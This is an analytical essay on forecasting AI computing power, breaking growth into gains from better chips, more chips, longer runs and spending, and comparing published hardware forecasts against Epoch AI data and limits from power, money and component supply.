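Forecasts of AI progress usually depend on the total computing power that a developer, or the whole world, will have. The speed of each GPU is only one input to that total.

### How the total is calculated

Forecasters can calculate the computing power that buyers add in a year in two ways, which should agree:

new computing power = spending × performance per dollar

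new computing power = number of chips × performance per chip

Huang's law describes only the last term of the second formula. Forecasters who start from budgets need performance per dollar, so they first have to adjust Huang's law for rising chip prices. Growth factors multiply in the same way, so if spending grows 1.7-fold a year and performance per dollar grows 1.5-fold, new computing power grows about 2.5-fold.

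A single training run depends on two more terms:

operations = number of chips × peak speed per chip × duration × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the program achieves. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, trained on 16,000 H100s for 72 days, according to Epoch AI. At a dense FP16 peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s each, those chips could have performed 10^26 operations in that time. The run took about 4 × 10^25, so utilisation was about 40%. The H100's advertised FP8 peak with sparsity is four times as high, so using it in the formula with the same 40% would overestimate the run's compute fourfold.

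### Current growth

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x per year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. The computation used to train frontier language models has grown 5x per year since 2020, and training costs are rising 3.5x per year. All these figures come from Epoch AI.

Sales add to the total stock of compute, which can grow at a different rate from sales. Epoch AI estimates that total capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, a period that includes the surge of 2023. If sales keep growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, growth in the stock will eventually slow to that rate. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of its July 2026 quarter, so the sales figures may be about to rise.

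### Better chips or more chips

Each of these growth rates is the product of a factor from better chips and a factor from everything else. The last column below gives the share of the doublings that came from better chips, which is the logarithm of the chip factor divided by the logarithm of the total.

| What grew | Period | Total growth per year | Better chips | Everything else | Share from better chips |
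|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power sold | 2023 to 2024 | 3.8 times | 1.23 (per dollar) | 3.1 | 15% |
| Computing power sold | 2024 to 2025 | 3.1 times | 1.91 (per dollar) | 1.63 | 57% |
| Computing power sold | Since 2023 or 2024 | 2.5 times | 1.49 (per dollar) | 1.68 | 44% |
| Frontier training runs | Since 2020 | 5 times | 1.43 (per dollar) | 3.5 | 22% |
| Large training runs | Since 2018 | 3.6 times | 1.41 (per chip) | 2.6 | 27% |
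| OpenAI's computing power | End of 2023 to end of 2025 | 4.1 times | 1.33 (per watt) | 3.1 | 20% |

The first two rows use Epoch AI's quarterly spending data, which total $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, in constant dollars. Better chips accounted for more than half of the growth only in 2025, when buyers switched to Blackwell, so the split in one year is a poor guide to the split in the next.

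The third row combines two trends that start in different years. The 49% yearly gain in performance per dollar runs from 2023, and the 2.5-fold growth in sales runs from 2024. The fourth row divides growth in training computation by growth in training costs, which is valid only if both trends cover the same years.

In the fifth row, Epoch AI separated the growth in training compute into faster chips (1.41 times a year), more chips (1.69) and longer runs (1.53). These multiply to 3.6, less than the 4.2 it measured directly, because the records for some models are incomplete. Utilisation may have added another factor of 1.1, but only 22 models had data on it. When the researchers started from 2017 instead of 2018, the gain per chip rose from 1.4 to 1.6 times a year, probably because the longer period includes more of the switch to tensor cores.

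OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its total power capacity over several years. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), its capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, while its computing power rose from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s to 1.7 million. Epoch AI calculated the computing power from the disclosed capacity and an estimated mix of Nvidia chips, so these figures don't independently measure the gain per watt. The 0.2 gigawatt figure is also heavily rounded.

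Better chips supplied less than half of the growth in every row except the one for Blackwell's first full year. They also supplied less than half in a recent quarter when Google's supplier Broadcom moved to more powerful chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the number of chips Broadcom shipped rose about 65% and their total computing power doubled, so the average chip was about 21% more powerful.

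Some of the other sources of growth are also limited. Frontier training runs have become 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, but Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer who starts later can use better hardware and algorithms. On current trends, runs will reach that length around 2027. If they then stopped getting longer, growth in training compute would fall from 5 times a year to about 3.6, unless developers used more chips to make up the difference.

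The leading developers have also been taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's tripled, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the total by the end of that year. If their combined share started at 20% and grew by a third each year, it would reach about 80% of all AI computing power within five years, and after that their computing power could hardly grow faster than the total.

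### Dally's split of the 10-million-fold rise

In the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, Dally attributes a 5,000-fold gain to faster GPUs and a 2,000-fold gain to using more of them. By that split, faster GPUs account for 12.3 of 23.3 doublings, or 53%, about twice their share of the growth in training runs since 2018.

Much of the difference comes from the number format. The factor of 5,000 uses Blackwell's sparse NVFP4 speed, but the models in Dally's comparison date from 2012 to about 2024. Blackwell chips only began to sell in volume at the end of that period, and Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest models of 2024, was trained in a 16-bit format.

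It can be fair to count speed gains from shorter number formats. In its well-known 2018 count of training computation, OpenAI treated every addition or multiplication as one operation "regardless of numerical precision" (quoted by AI Impacts). If Dally's demand figure follows the same convention, a 4-bit operation counts as much as a 32-bit one, and a 4-bit speed is a fair measure only for a run that used 4-bit numbers.

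The table shows how the split changes with the format, taking the K20X's 4 teraFLOP/s as the baseline. The last column gives the part explained by more GPUs, longer runs and better utilisation.

| GPU and training format | Peak speed (teraFLOP/s) | Gain per GPU | Remaining factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell, NVFP4 with sparsity (Dally) | 20,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Blackwell, dense NVFP4 with 15% of the work in BF16 | 6,100 | 1,500 | 6,500 |
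| Blackwell, dense FP8 | 4,400 | 1,100 | 9,000 |
| Blackwell, dense BF16 | 2,200 | 560 | 18,000 |
| H100, dense BF16 | 989 | 250 | 40,000 |

The last row is the closest match to Llama 3.1 405B. The second row is roughly the most a developer could justify for a training run today, since NVFP4 training recipes keep some layers in a higher-precision format and do not rely on structured sparsity.

Dally's split also leaves out duration. AlexNet trained on two GPUs for six days, and Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 GPUs for 72 days. That is 8,000 times as many GPUs running for 12 times as long, and each was about 250 times as fast as a K20X. Together these factors make 24 million, or 24.5 doublings, of which 13 came from more GPUs, 8 from faster ones and 3.6 from a longer run. Faster GPUs therefore contributed about a third. (Their true share is slightly higher, because AlexNet's GPUs were a generation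 older than the K20X.)

### Hardware rates in published forecasts

None of the main published forecasts assumes that hardware will improve as fast as the yearly version of Huang's law.

| Forecast | What improves | Growth per year | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Computation per dollar | 1.32 times | 4.0 times |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Computation per dollar | 1.41 times | 5.7 times |
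| Epoch AI, 2024 | Computation per watt | 1.28 times | 3.4 times |
| Dean, 2025 | Speed per unit of chip area | 1.35 times | 4.5 times |
| Huang's law, yearly version | Speed per GPU | 2.00 times | 32 times |

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" used comparisons with the human brain to guess how much computation it would take to train an AI system capable of transforming the economy, then estimated when developers could afford it. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years. The median answers of forecasters in a 2022 tournament implied that it would halve every 4.1 years.

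Cotra's hardware rate has held up well. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, performance per dollar has doubled roughly every 2.5 years since the early 2010s. But her overall forecast was too low. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a 2025 review by John Crox, which found that Cotra had underestimated the growth of "effective compute", a measure that also includes spending and better algorithms. Chips can explain only a little of this error, because even the recent 49% yearly gain in performance per dollar exceeds her assumption by just 13% a year.

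In 2024, Epoch AI examined whether training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, when they would reach 2 × 10^29 operations, 5,000 times as many as Llama 3.1 405B. The researchers expected chips to become four times as efficient by then, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit training to double efficiency once, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power required by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times Llama's 27 megawatts, or roughly 6 gigawatts. They concluded that such a run was feasible and that power would probably be the first limit.

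Treating a shorter number format as a one-time gain, rather than as part of a yearly trend, was sound. But the study forecast the next such gain too late. It had developers training in 8 bits in 2030, but Nvidia was already training large models in the 4-bit format NVFP4 by 2026. Training computation has also grown faster than the study assumed, by a factor of 5 a year instead of 4.

In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario AI 2027, Dean (2025) expected the world's stock of AI computing power to grow by a factor of 2.25 a year, combining a factor of 1.35 from better chips with a factor of 1.65 from making more of them. Dean measured chips by their speed per unit of area, so that a GPU with two dies would not count as an improvement just because it was larger. He forecast that the stock would reach the equivalent of 18 million H100s by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the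 equivalent of about 20 million had been sold by then, although perhaps only 12 to 16 million were in operation.

Dean came close partly because the forecast overestimated the initial stock but underestimated its growth. It started from 8.5 million at the end of 2024, whereas Epoch AI's estimate that the stock tripled in 2025 implies fewer than 7 million.

Dean's forecast for Rubin is harder to score because the result depends on the number format. Dean expected Rubin to be six times as fast as the H100 in FP16, but it was only four times as fast. Measured in bit-operations, which also account for Rubin's fast FP4 circuits, the gain is nearly nine times, so the forecast was too low for developers who can use 4-bit formats.

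Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, written in 2026 for a scenario about Europe's place in AI, puts more weight on the limits of manufacturing. It projects that yearly growth will slow from about 2.2 times now to 1.25 times by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of the lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Its total rises from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 by 2031, but measuring computing power in gigawatts leaves out improvements in chips. If computation per watt grew 1.28 to 1.40 times a year, this 12-fold rise in power would give a 42-fold to 66-fold rise in computing power.

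Forecasters disagree more about spending and construction than about chips. Epoch AI, for instance, estimates that each tenfold increase in a project's size adds about a year to its duration. On that assumption, the first trillion-dollar cluster would be completed around 2035 instead of 2030.

### Five years on a fixed budget

The assumed rate of hardware improvement matters most if spending stops growing. The table shows how much more computing power the same yearly budget would buy after five years, and how long it would be before that budget could buy 32 times as much.

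| Rate applied | Growth per year | Growth in five years | Years to reach 32 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang's law, yearly version | 2.00 times | 32 times | 5.0 |
| Performance per dollar since 2023 | 1.49 times | 7.3 times | 8.7 |
| 16-bit speed per chip | 1.36 times | 4.7 times | 11.3 |

Only the middle row is a measured rate per dollar. The other two describe speed per chip, so they apply to a budget only if prices stay constant. If the price of a data-centre GPU keeps doubling every five years, the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues found, the budget will buy half as many chips, and the gains in those two rows will fall to 16 times and 2.3 times.

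When budgets grow, the choice of growth rate matters less for when computing power reaches a given level, but no less for how much there is at a given date. Suppose that spending keeps growing by a factor of 1.63 a year, as it did from 2024 to 2025. After five years, new computing power would be 84 times its starting level with the measured rate and 368 times with a yearly doubling. The lower figure is less than a quarter of the higher one, but computing power growing at the measured rate would reach 368 times its starting level about 20 months later. With a flat budget, the corresponding delay is 3.7 years.

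### Five years on a fixed power supply

A data centre with a fixed power supply can increase its computing power only as fast as its equipment becomes more efficient. Even by Nvidia's advertised figures, efficiency grows much more slowly than a doubling every year. Rubin's peak performance is 12,500 times the K20X's, but at an estimated 1,800 watts it draws nearly eight times as much power, so the gain per watt is about 1,600 times.

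| Performance per watt | Growth per year | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised peak, K20X to Rubin | 1.71 times | 15 times |
| Leading chips (Rahman) | 1.40 times | 5.4 times |
| A100 to B200 | 1.32 times | 3.9 times |
| Epoch AI's 2024 assumption | 1.28 times | 3.4 times |
| Dense FP16, H100 to Rubin | 1.12 times | 1.8 times |

The second row comes from *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Rahman 2024), an Epoch AI analysis that gives a doubling time of two years. Epoch AI's more recent overview repeats the 40% but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, equivalent to only 29% a year. It also reports that the B200 does roughly three times as much computation per watt as the A100 did four years earlier, or 32% more each year. The evidence therefore favours an efficiency gain of between 3.4 and 5.4 times over five years, with the lower half of that range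 more likely.

As the last row shows, a site that replaced its H100s but kept using 16-bit arithmetic would gain far less.

These figures cover only the chips. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that an H100 rated at 700 watts needed about 1,700 watts of capacity once servers, networking and cooling were included. Operators can reduce that overhead, but this is another one-time gain, of at most about 2.4 times (1,700 / 700).

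### Which limit binds now

Component supply currently limits growth more directly than money or electricity does. Besides processor dies, an AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins the dies and the memory into one unit. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest chip designers used over 90% of the world's supply of both this memory and this packaging, but only about 12% of its advanced processor dies. Memory was perhaps the tightest constraint late that year. In June 2026 the energy analysts at Enverus named packaging as the main near-term bottleneck. According to Epoch AI, the hourly price of renting a GPU rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, which suggests that buyers could afford more chips than they could get.

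During such a shortage, the useful measure is speed per unit of packaging or memory. A second die takes up more packaging, so it does little to relieve the shortage. Newer GPUs also usually need more memory. Dean's figure of 1.35 times a year, which adjusts for chip area, is a better guide here than any version of Huang's law.

Electricity could become the tighter limit before 2030. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that AI-focused data centres will use three times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025. With efficiency gains of 3.4 to 5.4 times, that would support 10 to 16 times as much computing power, whereas growth of 2.5 times a year would bring it to 98 times the 2025 level by 2030. Either data centres will use far more electricity than the agency expects, or growth in computing power will slow sharply.

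Money may also run short. Epoch AI expects yearly investment in AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Once the leading developers can no longer increase their share of the world's chips, sustaining fourfold yearly growth would require that investment to rise 2.7-fold every year if performance per dollar keeps improving at its current rate. Even if performance per dollar doubled every year, investment would have to double as well.
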